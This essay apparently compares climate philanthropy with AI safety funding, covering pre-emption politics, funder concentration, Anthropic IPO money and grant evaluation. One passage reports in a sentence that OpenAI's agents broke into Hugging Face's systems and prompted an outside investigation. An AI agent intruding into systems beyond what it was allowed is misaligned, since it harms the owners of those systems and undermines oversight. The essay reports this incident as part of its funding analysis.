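Like the companies in USCAP, Anthropic expects regulation, is helping to write it and would rather have one national rule than 50 state ones. Waxman could offer companies free permits, and the nearest equivalent in AI is pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws. Safety groups could offer the industry pre-emption in return for federal rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against such a bargain because Democrats would demand exceptions, each exception would lose Republican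 votes, and safety advocates who abandoned their allies would struggle to build another coalition.

The two cases also differ. USCAP's blueprint was a compromise between companies and environmental groups, while Anthropic's bill came from one company, and the safety groups first objected to it in public instead of amending it in private. Anthropic is also a major donor to the largest safety network, whereas Duke Energy was not a major donor to the environmental movement. Nobody has shown that Anthropic tells Public First Action what to support. But if the two ever disagree about a bill, Public First Action will have to choose between following its own judgement and pleasing a donor that has given it $40 million. A foundation could make that choice easier by replacing some of Anthropic's money.

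The companies in USCAP were also supposed to bring Republican votes. Anthropic is badly placed to do that, because allies of President Trump have been attacking it. Leading the Future has pointed out that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, and on this it is right. Reconciliation probably won't help, since it covers budget measures. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats, which would leave them needing

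60 − 56 = 4 Republican votes

to end a filibuster, and 11 to override a veto. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advises campaigners to pass something soon after the midterms, before the next primaries make compromise harder. Public First tried to elect Republicans who would support such a law. Of the five Gage lists, only Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, won.

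## Concentrated funding: few grantees in climate, few funders in AI safety

The groups that spent heavily on the 2026 elections raised money from companies, unions and rich individuals. The rest of the AI safety field relies far more on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Critics of climate philanthropy complained instead that several foundations gave most of their money to the same few groups.

A field's funding can be concentrated in its sources, its recipients, or both. If one billionaire supports 500 small charities, the funding is concentrated at the source but spread across many recipients. The reverse is true if half a million people all give to one charity.

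Critics say concentrated funding can do two kinds of harm. Good ideas may go unfunded because the few people who choose the grants dislike them or never hear of them. Grantees may also stop disagreeing with their funders for fear of losing money. Having few funders makes both harms more likely, since a group that the main funder rejects has nowhere else to apply. Having few grantees mainly hurts new ideas, and is less likely to silence the grantees, because a large group with many donors can offend one and still get money from the others.

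### Where the climate money went

About half of the $368 million in Nisbet's 2011 count went to 25 groups. Nisbet describes almost all of them as professional national organisations that did legal and policy analysis and negotiated in Washington. The largest recipient, the Bipartisan Policy Center, got about 9% of the total. Nine foundations supplied the money. A group that one of them turned down could try the other eight, but they were likely to give similar answers because all nine had sponsored *Design to Win* or followed its advice.

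The complaint about silenced grantees is older and concerns the Energy Foundation. Mark Dowie, a journalist who wrote a critical history of American foundations, alleged that grantees who questioned the Energy Foundation's policy goals were "kept on a short lease" by warnings that they might lose their funding. Other critics said it sidelined activist and consumer groups when it worked on reforming electric utilities. Because several foundations let the Energy Foundation's staff choose their grantees, a group that fell out with the staff could lose all those donors at once. But grantees saved time by applying to one place instead of several.

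Dowie's charge is hard to check. He interviewed Hal Harvey, who then ran the Energy Foundation, but left out Harvey's side of the story. Threats to withdraw grants are rarely written down, and grantees who give in to them have little reason to talk about it.

In *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* (2005; journal version 2007), Delfin and Tang tested the claim that foundations favour the best-known national environmental groups, such as the Sierra Club and EDF. They looked at 1,118 environmental grants made in 2000 by 20 California foundations, including Hewlett, Packard and the Energy Foundation. The best-known national groups received only 11% of the grants. Their average grant was larger than other groups' ($367,000 against $222,000), but the difference was not statistically significant. Foundations tended to pick local groups for local work and national groups for national work.

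Delfin and Tang concluded that the pattern was much more complicated than the critics claimed. Their figures for air pollution and climate change, however, give the critics some support. National groups received larger grants in this area, averaging $143,000 against $68,000 for other groups, and their share of the money was

$1.43 million ÷ $3.21 million = 45%.

This covers only 36 grants. Delfin and Tang suggest that foundations chose national groups because climate work needed technical expertise that smaller groups lacked, and they may well be right.

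The study does not contradict Nisbet's finding, because it covers a year long before *Design to Win* and measures whether famous groups got most of the money, not whether a few groups did. A huge grant to an obscure research centre would count as evidence against favouritism, even though it would concentrate the money. Funding was also concentrated among donors, with Packard alone supplying 69% of the money in the study.

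Delfin and Tang also surveyed the grantees in 2004, and 117 of 417 replied. Foundations supplied 40% of their budgets on average. Most said that grants had helped their finances and strategy, though they also reported some harm to their leadership. Delfin and Tang took this as a sign that foundations had strengthened the groups more than they had tamed them. But groups that hope for another grant have a reason to speak well of foundations, so the survey is weak evidence that they felt free to disagree with their funders.

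In the survey, groups with more paying members depended less on foundations, which suggests one way groups can protect themselves. EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council both relied heavily on the Ford Foundation at first, then built up memberships in the 1980s after Ford turned to other issues.

Nisbet thinks dependence on foundations also discourages outside criticism. In *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion* (Issues in Science and Technology), he points out that the foundations behind climate policy also pay for much academic research and nonprofit journalism. So the people best placed to criticise these foundations may hope for grants from them. AI safety has the same problem. 80,000 Hours, which has published some of the best figures on the field's funding, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

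### How much comes from one funder

Donors gave a total of about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, probably because it leaves out AI policy. By the same measure, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

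Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding is less clear. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the funder supplied well over half through 2024, but its share for 2024 alone may have been lower. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. Including its AI policy grants would raise the share, but they would have to be large to take it well above half. Coefficient Giving's budget has since grown about sixfold, so its share may have risen.

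Several other funders publish totals, but they are much smaller.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | planned for 2026 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | total raised when it announced its first 60 grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | just under $35 million | since 2017, all causes |
| AI Safety Fund | a little over $10 million | total |

The British government leads the Alignment Project, which other partners also fund, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The table leaves out Jaan Tallinn's grants and the donors Longview Philanthropy advises, so it understates the alternative sources of funding.

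AI safety funding is also becoming concentrated among a few recipients. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does mathematical and experimental research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If all three grants count towards the $1 billion for 2026, they make up nearly 30% of it. Resolution's share is about 16%, compared with 9% for the Bipartisan Policy Center in Nisbet's count. The comparison is a little unfair, since the AI grants will pay for several years of work and Nisbet's total covers three years of grants.

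The grant to Resolution shows why a very large funder can be useful. It is roughly four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, so none of the other funders in the table could have made it. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Five funders would probably have taken longer to agree on their shares.

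But Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only initial funder. Coefficient Giving has promised $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it can show results. Until then, Resolution would be taking a risk if it quarreled with Coefficient Giving about which research matters.

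### The main funder's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more funders, partly because some good projects do not suit Good Ventures, its largest source of money, and partly because groups working on policy need funders who match their audience. A conservative group, for instance, benefits from conservative donors.

Many of Good Ventures' top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Each dollar such a group raises elsewhere therefore lets it accept almost one more dollar from Good Ventures. This limit protects the group's independence, but a group that cannot find other donors cannot grow, however much Good Ventures would like to give.

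Coefficient Giving says it made a mistake by responding too slowly as AI systems became more capable and technical safety research became more valuable. Another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already making grants in the area. This is better evidence for having several funders than any general argument, because the two funders judged the opportunity differently and Coefficient Giving later came to agree with the other fund.

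Coefficient Giving also says that it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones that Good Ventures makes in AI safety. Outsiders can't check this estimate, which is part of an appeal to donors. A donor who takes Coefficient Giving's recommendations may fund projects that Good Ventures won't, but the same staff still decide which projects are good, so a donor needs another source of advice to correct their blind spots. Coefficient Giving says it is glad that Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently.

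### One funder or five

More funders also means more chances for somebody to fund a bad project. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual idea. With one funder, the idea has a 30% chance of getting money. With five funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

Now suppose that each funder also has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, such as a clumsy campaign that turns a political party against AI safety. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

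1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the project, and that person may be wrong.

| Independent funders | Good idea gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |

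Going from one funder to five raises the good idea's chance of being funded by 53 percentage points and the harmful project's by 31. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, five funders are better than one unless the harm from a bad project is more than about 1.7 times the benefit from a good one. That is unlikely in research but quite possible in political campaigns.

Adding a second funder makes the most difference. It raises the good idea's chance of being funded by 21 percentage points and the harmful project's by only 9, while a sixth funder would add about 5 and 6 points, respectively. AI safety has one funder much larger than the rest, so it would gain more from a second funder of similar size than climate philanthropy would from another foundation.

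The opposite arrangement lets any one of several people block a grant. If all five funders had to approve, the harmful project would almost never get money, but the good idea would have only a 0.3⁵ chance, or about a quarter of 1%. Edouard Morena makes a similar complaint about the climate funders' network.

A single funder faces the same choice internally. To make faster decisions, Coefficient Giving now requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant. In one case, it approved $10 million for an institute that aims to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder. Requiring fewer approvals makes it easier to fund both unusual ideas and mistakes, so one large funder behaves a little more like several small ones. But the change helps only if staff feel free to back projects that their colleagues doubt.

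### When the funders know each other

The figures for five funders assume that each decides independently, but AI safety funders draw on a very small group of people. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Hazell himself moved from Coefficient Giving to another funder, the Astralis Foundation. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety.

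Suppose that half the time all five funders follow a shared opinion, and the other half they decide independently. The good idea's chance of getting money is then

½ × 30% + ½ × 83% = 57%,

and the harmful project's chance is about 25%. If they always follow the shared opinion, the chances are the same as with one funder, 30% and 10%.

A shared record that leaves out funders' opinions could still warn them if an applicant had misled a previous donor. If such warnings halved each funder's chance of backing the harmful project, to 5%, the chance that at least one of five backed it would fall from 41% to 23%, while the chance that at least one backed the good idea would stay at 83%. But a cautious funder could easily read even a factual entry, such as "Two founders left within a year", as advice to reject the applicant.

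Hiring more grantmakers from outside this group would also help with the shortage of staff time, which already limits how much funders can give. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, admitted that a lack of staff had held back its grants, but said that when his team looked for excellent projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were ready for funding. The field may have lacked good projects, the same people may have been looking in the same places, or researchers may not have bothered to develop projects that no known funder wanted.

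It is hard to tell how often grantees keep quiet, because funders are the people least likely to hear about it. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it can be hard to believe positive feedback when so much money is involved, and the guide warns that applicants may treat a grantmaker's passing thought as a condition of the grant. A funder can therefore silence disagreement without meaning to. Nobody has published a survey of AI safety grantees that tests this, so a charge like Dowie's remains unproven in AI safety too.

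### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money for AI safety may come from shares in the companies that safety groups want to watch or regulate, a problem that climate philanthropy largely avoided. The Hewlett, Packard and McKnight fortunes did not come from fossil fuels, so a strict climate law would not have emptied their endowments. Two founding donors of the Energy Foundation, Pew and Rockefeller, did come from oil fortunes, but those families had made their money generations earlier.

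Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. But the founders' promise is described in the company's own filing as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

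Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Some donors plan to support global health or animal welfare, and at least one founder is expected to give to a savings programme for American children. But even a small share would change the field. If the founders spent $112 billion evenly over 20 years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, that would be

$112 billion ÷ 20 × 10% = $560 million a year,

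or more than half of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026. The field would then have several more large donors, which is what Coefficient Giving wants. But they would all have made their money from the same company, and many would have worked together for years.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. Her main example is Redwood Research, one of two outside investigators OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Redwood could be independent because Coefficient Giving, not OpenAI, paid for its work. An investigator whose donors hold shares in the company under investigation would be in a weaker position, because a damning report could shrink its next grant.

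Coefficient Giving also has this problem to some degree. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. That removes the most obvious conflict, but the nonprofit can still give away more if Anthropic's shares rise, and a donor would have to sell the shares to remove the conflict altogether.

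Funders can also let someone else choose the grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the project's total. The project is government-led, so researchers do not have to please OpenAI directly, but the people running it might still hesitate to offend a donor of that size.

So far, the prospect of Anthropic's money has not kept critics quiet. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, including a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares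 until spring 2027. It will be clearer whether the money discourages criticism once groups that criticise Anthropic have grants from its staff to lose.

### If the shares crash

This money could be unreliable, as changes in Anthropic's share price have already shown. The founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private price in October and about $131 billion after the first day of trading. Nolan reported on 28 November that the company's value had fallen towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

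The founders could give steadily through such swings because their fortunes are far larger than the field's yearly budget. A lasting crash would be worse. Suppose AI safety groups spend $2 billion a year, half of it from donors who hold AI shares. If the shares lose 60% of their value and those donors cut their giving in proportion, the groups lose $600 million, or 30% of their income. Groups that hired because of the boom would have to lay off many staff.

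Something similar has happened before. Sam Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long supported AI safety. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, his Future Fund stopped paying grants, leaving people who had quit their jobs to start AI safety projects without funding. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Adding more funders would not help much, though, if they all held the same shares.

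Coefficient Giving is nonetheless encouraging grantees to expand now. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. It also wants the field to be ready for the new donors, though it admits that nobody knows how much they will give or when. The plan is reasonable if Coefficient Giving's own grants can sustain the larger groups through a bad year, but it is risky for a group that expands because it expects gifts from Anthropic's staff.

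Funders also have a reason to keep the shares. They should be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent, and least if progress stalls and the work can wait. Keeping them gives a safety funder more money when it needs more. This works if the shares fall because progress slows. But they could also fall after a serious accident, or after the discovery that a company had hidden a dangerous flaw, and outside investigators would then lose funding when the public most needed them.

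Funders could spread the risk by sending money from AI shares to other causes. Coefficient Giving, for example, has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). A malaria charity takes no position on AI regulation that a donor with AI shares might want to suppress. A donor who also has other wealth could use the AI shares for bed nets and the other money for groups that investigate AI companies. Anthropic's founders and staff mostly lack that choice, because nearly all their wealth is in one company. They could instead sell some shares once the rules allow and pay for several years of a watchdog's work in advance, so that the watchdog would keep the money even if the shares crashed or the donors disliked one of its reports.

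## Feedback: how funders find out whether a strategy worked

A funder can protect its grantees from a crash and still not know whether their work does any good. In April 2013, less than three years after the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade, Hewlett's staff told Cari Tuna and Alexander Berger that Hewlett's grantees, along with others, had helped to win policies that would cut emissions in 2030 by 11 Gt. *Design to Win* had expected that much from its chosen priorities, but this was only about a third of the cut it said the world needed. According to GiveWell's notes, the funders hoped to win another 10 to 12 Gt. Yet *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther 2018) covers much the same record and concludes that climate philanthropy had failed.

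Feedback is information about past grants that can help a funder make better ones. The funder needs to know whether the outcome it wanted occurred, whether its grants helped cause it, and whether the decision to make them was sound given what it knew at the time. These answers can differ, because a law may pass without the funder's help and a failed campaign may still have been worth funding.

### Eleven gigatons and a failure

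Hewlett's staff compared future emissions with a forecast, while Gunther compared current emissions with past ones. He pointed out that the world's annual emissions had grown from 35 billion tons to nearly 50 billion in two decades. *Design to Win* had forecast about 60 Gt for 2030. Taking 11 Gt from that leaves

60 − 11 = 49 Gt,

which is about the level that alarmed Gunther. The policies could work exactly as Hewlett's staff expected, and emissions would still be nowhere near the 30 Gt that the plan required.

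A forecast is the fairer comparison for judging grants, since emissions would have kept growing without new policies. But nobody can observe what would have happened, and funders' forecasts have differed widely. In a letter to The Chronicle of Philanthropy answering Gunther, Eric Heitz of the Energy Foundation and Charlotte Pera of ClimateWorks wrote that the world was heading for roughly 3°C of warming by 2100 instead of 5°C. Two years later, the ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that the world had been heading for more than 4°C. Ahmed reports in *Liberal philanthropy is dooming the planet to climate disaster, documents reveal* that Hewlett's strategy for 2018 to 2023 put the figure at 6–8°C and credited civil society and governments with halving it.

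| Who made the claim | Earlier path | New path | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateWorks, 2020 | more than 4°C | roughly 3°C | more than 1°C |
| Heitz and Pera, 2018 | 5°C | roughly 3°C | about 2°C |
| Hewlett, 2018 | 6–8°C | 3–4°C | 3–4°C |

The three claims roughly match on where the world was heading but differ on how bad things would otherwise have been, and so on how much improvement there is to take credit for.

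Ahmed, a fierce critic of the foundations, objects to the new path rather than the old one, because the new path assumes that governments will keep their 2015 Paris promises. He cites a 2017 comment in Nature which found that every major industrialised country was failing to do so. The 11 Gt figure has a similar weakness, because it counts the emissions cuts expected from policies before they happen. The policies that Hewlett's staff praised in 2013 included an American fuel economy standard of 54.5 miles per gallon, adopted in 2012. The EPA scrapped its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, so some of the cuts that looked secure in 2013 may never happen.

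Neither side established what the grants had caused. Hewlett's staff said the foundation's impact was hard to determine because so many others were involved, and that cheap natural gas had made policies against coal easier to adopt. Gunther conceded that nobody can know whether smarter philanthropy would have changed the result. He still judged the funders by outcomes, asking how else anyone should judge them.

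Fred Krupp of EDF answered this well. He wrote that by Gunther's test, the movement had been a success two years earlier, when governments reached the Paris agreement and Obama was limiting power plant emissions. The same test would have made climate philanthropy a success again in August 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act passed, and a failure in July 2025. Funders can learn little about their grants from a test whose result depends on who is in government.

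### What the foundations disclosed

Gunther also complained that almost no funder had published an assessment of its climate work. He knew of two exceptions, the research that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for after the cap-and-trade defeat and Gayle Peterson's study of ClimateWorks. Peterson's study became public only when WikiLeaks released emails from the account of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member.

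Foundations had disclosed somewhat more than this. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a different foundation from the Family Fund, reviewed its own programme four months after the Senate gave up on a climate bill. In *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010*, Northrop and Bailey (2010) report that the fund had spent $38.5 million on climate change in pursuit of a global treaty and an effective federal policy, and admit that it achieved neither.

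They also write that many of the fund's strategies had met their short-term objectives. For instance, more than 800 cities had promised to cut emissions from their own buildings and vehicles, and nearly 25 states had drawn up climate plans. The fund had backed this work partly because it expected state and local action to influence Congress. The federal law did not follow, so the number of cities was a poor measure of progress towards the goal. A funder that tracks such a number should also check whether the next step is happening, in this case whether senators from those states are changing their minds.

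Northrop and Bailey ran the programme they reviewed, and most of their lessons recommend more of what it already did, such as supporting business and national security groups. The main exception, a call for "less groupthink around policy options", appears in the summary but not in the fuller list of lessons at the end.

The Oak Foundation hired outside evaluators to review its environmental grants from 2009 to 2014, which included about $102 million for climate work. For *Environment Programme Evaluation* (2015), Ferm, Daudon and colleagues interviewed 50 people, most of whom Oak had suggested, and made no field visits. They acknowledged that without a counterfactual they could assess only a "plausible contribution to impact", but they thought it highly likely that the world would have made less progress on carbon pricing and emissions without Oak and its peers.

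The people the evaluators interviewed praised Oak for taking risks and paying for grantees' general costs, but some found its priorities unclear. The evaluators listed the creation of ClimateWorks' global network among the most effective things Oak had supported, although one of Peterson's interviewees had called ClimateWorks an "epic failure". Because so few people spoke on each topic, the findings depend heavily on whom the evaluators interviewed. The evaluators also did not look closely at what happened to the money Oak's grantees passed on to other groups, which was about 30% of Oak's environment budget in 2013.

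In 2017 Hewlett also commissioned two outside experts in policy and evaluation, David Gardiner and Jim Wolf, to assess its previous five years of climate grants. According to the foundation, their main question was whether philanthropy was on the right path to support the deep emissions cuts needed to limit warming to two degrees. That question was useful for planning new grants, but answering it is different from finding out what the earlier grants had achieved. Gardiner and Wolf used qualitative methods, and Hewlett drew on their paper to write its next strategy. That November its board approved $600 million over five years, which the foundation says was its largest commitment to any cause at the time.

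The best evaluation design came just after Gunther's article. For MacArthur Foundation's *Climate Solutions Big Bet* (2018), two consulting firms recorded conditions in the United States in 2012 and in India in 2015, generally before MacArthur's grants began, so that MacArthur could measure later changes. Having this baseline makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. The firms found that climate change had made up 0.46% of what American candidates and policymakers talked about in 2012, and that political discussion was changing more slowly than MacArthur had hoped.

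But a baseline shows only that something changed, not what caused it. The electricity generated by large American solar plants grew from 4.3 million megawatt hours in 2012 to 36 million in 2016. Solar panels were getting cheaper everywhere, so MacArthur could not take the increase as a measure of its success.

Evaluation also competes with grants for money. The Hewlett Foundation aims to spend the equivalent of 2% of its grants on evaluation, which would be $12 million on a $600 million programme. Its *Evaluation quality and spending analysis* (2018) reports that the foundation had not yet reached that goal, and advises spending on better evaluations rather than simply more of them.

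### What GiveWell learned from history

Seven months after the meeting at Hewlett, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013). He asked whether there were compelling cases of grants changing policy, and whether grants succeeded often enough to give a good return. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which became the main funder of AI safety, so the review shows what that funder thought it could learn from the past.

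He found plenty of claims but no systematic study of many campaigns, and the experts he asked did not know of one. The largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to assess because they had taken a decade or more and involved many other people.

His most detailed example was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's work against smoking, which cost about $700 million. If it reduced the number of smokers by 10 million, the cost was

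$700 million ÷ 10 million = $70 per person.

GiveWell's top charity at the time cost about $80 per year of life saved, so the campaign looks like a bargain if quitting smoking adds several years to a life. The foundation's own evaluation put the number of people who quit at 5.3 to 14.2 million, or about $132 to $49 per person. Karnofsky stressed that he had not checked these figures. Even if the true number was only a tenth as large, at a cost of $700 per person, the campaign would still have cost $70 per year of life if each person gained ten years.

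Karnofsky decided to make policy grants without waiting for better evidence. He reasoned that a philanthropist's money should have more effect in politics than in global health, because Americans spent about $3 billion a year on lobbying, while the world spent about $30 billion on global health aid. He granted that the comparison might be unfair. The figures show how cheaply a funder can become an important player in politics, but the backers of cap-and-trade lost despite being important players. His decision was still reasonable, because nobody had shown that policy grants had poor returns, and compiling the history might have taken many years.

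### No tons to count

Climate funders can measure emissions, though they argue about credit and baselines. AI safety funders mostly want to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, so they cannot track their progress by measuring a decline in harm.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year or, thanks to good grants, 0.5% a year. A year then passes without one. The probability that the risk is the lower figure rises from 50% to

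0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.99) = 50.1%.

After ten safe years it is still only about 51%. Funders therefore cannot wait for the outcome to show them whether their grants work.

A grant manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Jason Green-Lowe that funders measure projects in "micro-dooms". One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100. The measure resembles the climate funders' tons per dollar, but two grantmakers' estimates for the same project could differ a hundredfold, and they would never find out whose was closer. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.

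### Scores or judgement

Green-Lowe thinks funders rely far too much on judgement. After several of them turned down his Center for AI Policy, he complained that he had never known what standard it had to meet. None had told him how many meetings with congressional staff or edits to bills they expected for $2 million.

He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where federal law required written scoring. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers could not count, and everyone could see the results.

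Under one proposal, AI safety funders would publish their criteria, give each a weight and score every application. They could still overrule the scores if they explained why in writing. Applicants would then know what to aim for, and grantmakers would be less likely to favour projects just because they resemble their own past work. By the proposal's estimate, developing and explaining such a system would cost about half a percent of the money granted.

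The funders do have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published six for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager scored each application from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund paid if the average met a cut-off, which was 2.9 at one point. Green-Lowe objects that a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it.

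One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would exploit published targets, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings. That would help, but his experience with homelessness applies only partly to AI safety. Inspectors can see within months whether a shelter has provided clean beds, but they can't see whether a meeting in Congress has made a catastrophe less likely. A precise scoring system could therefore reward the wrong work for years.

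Climate funders had written priorities and a common measure, but they still didn't estimate how much carbon policy would achieve, and they later neglected carbon removal. Because *Design to Win* stated its assumptions, though, readers can now see that it assumed the United States would eventually adopt a carbon price. This is a good reason to publish criteria, even if the scores themselves are unreliable.

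Since 2016, Open Philanthropy has defended its reliance on judgement under the name "hits-based giving". It argues that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a funder does, as they do for most of a venture capitalist's profits, so it was willing to make grants that were more than 90% likely to fail. It also argues that a funder that demands strong evidence or wide agreement will reject the unusual projects most likely to become hits, and that funders' staff cannot always fully justify their best choices in writing.

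It is hard to tell a good hits-based funder from a bad one. Suppose each grant costs $1 million and a hit is worth $100 million. A funder with good judgement picks grants with a 5% chance of becoming hits, while one with poor judgement picks grants with a 1% chance and only breaks even on average. If the grants are independent, the chance that a funder has no hits is as follows:

| Number of grants | No hits, good judgement | No hits, poor judgement |
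|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

In hits-based giving, where a funder expects most grants to fail and a few to succeed greatly, twenty failures in a row would not prove much, but a hundred would be strong evidence of poor judgement. The funder therefore still has to track its results over the long run. It also has to recognise which grants succeeded. A venture capitalist can look at the share price, while an AI safety funder may have to decide whether a paper or a law reduced the risk.

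### What AI safety funders publish

These funders mostly disclose how they choose grants, along with some mistakes. Coefficient Giving has admitted it was too slow to expand its technical safety grants. The Long-Term Future Fund published sample portfolios showing which kinds of grant it would make at different budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund passes on anonymous comments from its recommenders and lets applicants ask follow-up questions once. One recommender told Green-Lowe's group that they were not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Such comments help show how independent the recommenders' judgements are.

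Longview says it gives donors numerical predictions of a grant's main results when it recommends the grant. Such predictions can test a funder's judgement long before anyone knows whether the grants reduced the risk. If a funder gives a 70% chance to each of 50 events, such as a new group hiring five researchers within a year or a senator introducing a particular bill, about 35 of them should happen. If only 20 do, the funder is overconfident and should discount its staff's enthusiasm for the next proposal. The predictions would also record what the funder believed when it made the grant. Northrop and Bailey wrote that the Rockefeller Brothers Fund was far from where it had thought it would be in 2010, but they didn't say how likely it had thought success was.

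Scores could also help funders estimate what would have happened without a grant. With a cut-off of 2.9, an applicant who scored 3.0 got a grant and one who scored 2.8 did not, though the fund thought them almost equally promising. If those just above the line went on to do much more safety research than those just below it, the grants probably made the difference. The comparison would need dozens of applicants near the line, and it would miss effects on anyone else. It could work for the small research and training grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made, but not for a campaign to pass a law or for Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, because neither can be compared with a nearly identical project that just missed out on funding.

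## Argument by analogy: when a climate lesson applies to AI safety

AI safety funders get little feedback on their own grants, so it is tempting to borrow lessons from climate philanthropy, which started earlier and has had longer to see its results. Each borrowed lesson is an argument by analogy, with this form:

1. A strategy failed in climate because of a certain condition.
2. The same condition holds in AI safety.
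3. So the strategy will probably fail in AI safety.

Most of the disputes about climate philanthropy concern the first premise, for example whether the cap-and-trade bill failed because it lacked organised supporters. The second is a claim about AI, and no amount of climate history can settle it. A funder who is 60% sure of the first and, if it is true, 50% sure of the second should be only

60% × 50% = 30%

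sure that the lesson applies for the reason given. The strategy might still fail for some other reason.

Funders have to check each lesson from a defeat separately, because one may apply to AI while another doesn't. The climate bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and so will an AI safety law. But the climate bill also divided Democrats by region. An AI law would do the same only if some states depended on unregulated AI the way West Virginia depends on coal, and none obviously does.

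### What the published comparisons conclude

The most hopeful comparison is Steve Newman's 2023 article *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Newman advises people who worry about AI to build organisations that get to know politicians and officials over many years, and to win small victories that get the public used to the idea of regulating AI. His main evidence is the Inflation Reduction Act, which was then less than a year old. Many of its details were recent, but the groups that worked them out had often existed for much longer. Congress has since cut much of the law, so it is now a weaker example of lasting success, but it still supports Newman's point that a group has to exist before the chance to legislate comes along.

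*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, is gloomier and lists five mistakes that AI safety might repeat. Climate advocates presented a temperature target as the threshold for catastrophe, treated adapting to warming as giving up, wrote off China, relied on facts and fear to persuade people, and expected a crisis to make governments act.

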